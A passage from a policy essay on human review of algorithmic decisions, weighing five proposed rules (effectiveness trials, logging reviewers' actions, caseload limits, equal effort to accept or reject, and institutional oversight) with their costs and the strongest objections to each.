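AI agents complicate both approaches. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, so people have to supervise while the system runs. For example, an agent collecting payment records might confuse two people with the same name, then write a reasonable-sounding refusal based on the wrong person's debts. An officer who reads only the refusal would have no reason to question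 it.

### Proposals for stronger rules

Five proposals would give regulators more to work with.

| Proposal | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of effectiveness before sale | Trials with typical reviewers, repeated after major updates | The vendor, then its customers through higher prices |
| Logging of reviewers' actions | Some storage and analysis, and a loss of privacy at work | The deployer and its reviewers |
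| Limits on caseload | More staff or slower decisions | The deployer, and applicants who wait longer |
| Equal effort to accept and to reject | A modest redesign, and possibly more time on each agreement | The vendor, then the deployer |
| Institutional oversight | A written justification, experiments and public review | The public agency, and so taxpayers |

A regulator could require vendors to show, before selling a product, how many errors typical users catch and how many correct outputs they reject. The best objection is that the result depends on the conditions of the trial. Rested recruiters with five minutes per application may catch most planted errors, but a customer's recruiters might have only 72 seconds. Requiring the vendor to publish the workload with the result, such as "60% of planted errors at 80 applications a day", would reduce this problem, because an employer that assigned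 400 a day couldn't rely on the figure. Small vendors would still struggle to pay for repeated trials, but could perhaps share the cost of testing a common screen design.

**Logging reviewers' actions.** The AI Act's general logging duty doesn't require a record of who reviewed a job or loan application. A stronger rule could require a record of when each reviewer opened a file, which documents they looked at and what they decided. The ICO already expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them.

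The strongest objection is surveillance of reviewers. The EDPS's checklist has organisations measure reviewers' reaction times, which a manager could use to rank staff by speed. Named records could also make people less willing to disagree with the software. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) notes that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right. The law could let only an independent auditor see names, limit managers to team totals, and ban using the logs to set pay or discipline staff. But team totals can hide one person who approves everything, and the ICO wants organisations to be able to re-review decisions if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

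**Limits on caseload.** Reviewing 10,000 applications takes 25 working days at 400 a day and 100 at 100 a day. The EDPS suggests a maximum workload for each shift, and the ICO calls for manageable caseloads, but neither gives a figure. It would be hard to choose a single figure for both knee scans and benefit claims, and a limit gives reviewers time without making them use it. Deployers could instead set their own limits and justify them by timing how long it takes to read real files. An employer might respond to a limit by fully automating more decisions where the law allows, which would leave some applicants with no review.

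Requiring **equal effort** for agreement and disagreement would address the imbalance found at the Home Office and in Polish job centres, where only people who disagreed with the software had to give a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends documenting a reason for both. If a recruiter agrees with 9,500 of 10,000 recommendations and each reason takes 20 seconds, explaining the agreements adds about 53 hours. The best objection is that most of those hours go to recommendations that were right. A faster design would make both choices a single click and ask for reasons in a random 5% of cases, whichever way the recruiter decided. That would take under three hours, but it would leave most overrides unexplained.

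Under Green's proposal for institutional oversight, a public agency would have to justify both the algorithm and the human role before using either. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is, as Green believes police facial recognition is. It would then consider how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. It would keep untrustworthy algorithms out of decisions that need a lot of discretion, and could let trustworthy ones largely automate decisions that need little. In the remaining cases, people would decide without the algorithm unless rigorous research showed it helped them.

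Green wants experiments before an agency adopts an algorithm that people would work with. Quick online studies with members of the public could show where the collaboration fails, and laboratory studies with practitioners would follow. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Human oversight would be presumed not to work until the agency shows that it does. The EDPS makes a similar but milder suggestion, that if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding by itself and provide effective oversight on that basis.

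The public would then review the agency's report. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure for new regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them. Under this process, the Polish labour ministry would have had to explain publicly how clerks who had a few minutes per person were supposed to correct a profile.

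The best objection is that if officials currently make biased or inconsistent decisions, people continue to suffer from them while the agency runs experiments and holds hearings. A council may also approve a bad system because it saves money or because voters dislike the people it affects. Green would limit the process to high-stakes uses, which reduces the delay but doesn't guarantee good judgment. Still, public review can address objections that a high detection rate wouldn't resolve. Even if reviewers caught 95% of a facial recognition system's wrong matches, residents could reasonably object to the police scanning every face in the street.

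The proposal is harder to apply to private companies. A bank could give a regulator its justification and test results in confidence, but a city council would not vote on the bank's credit model.
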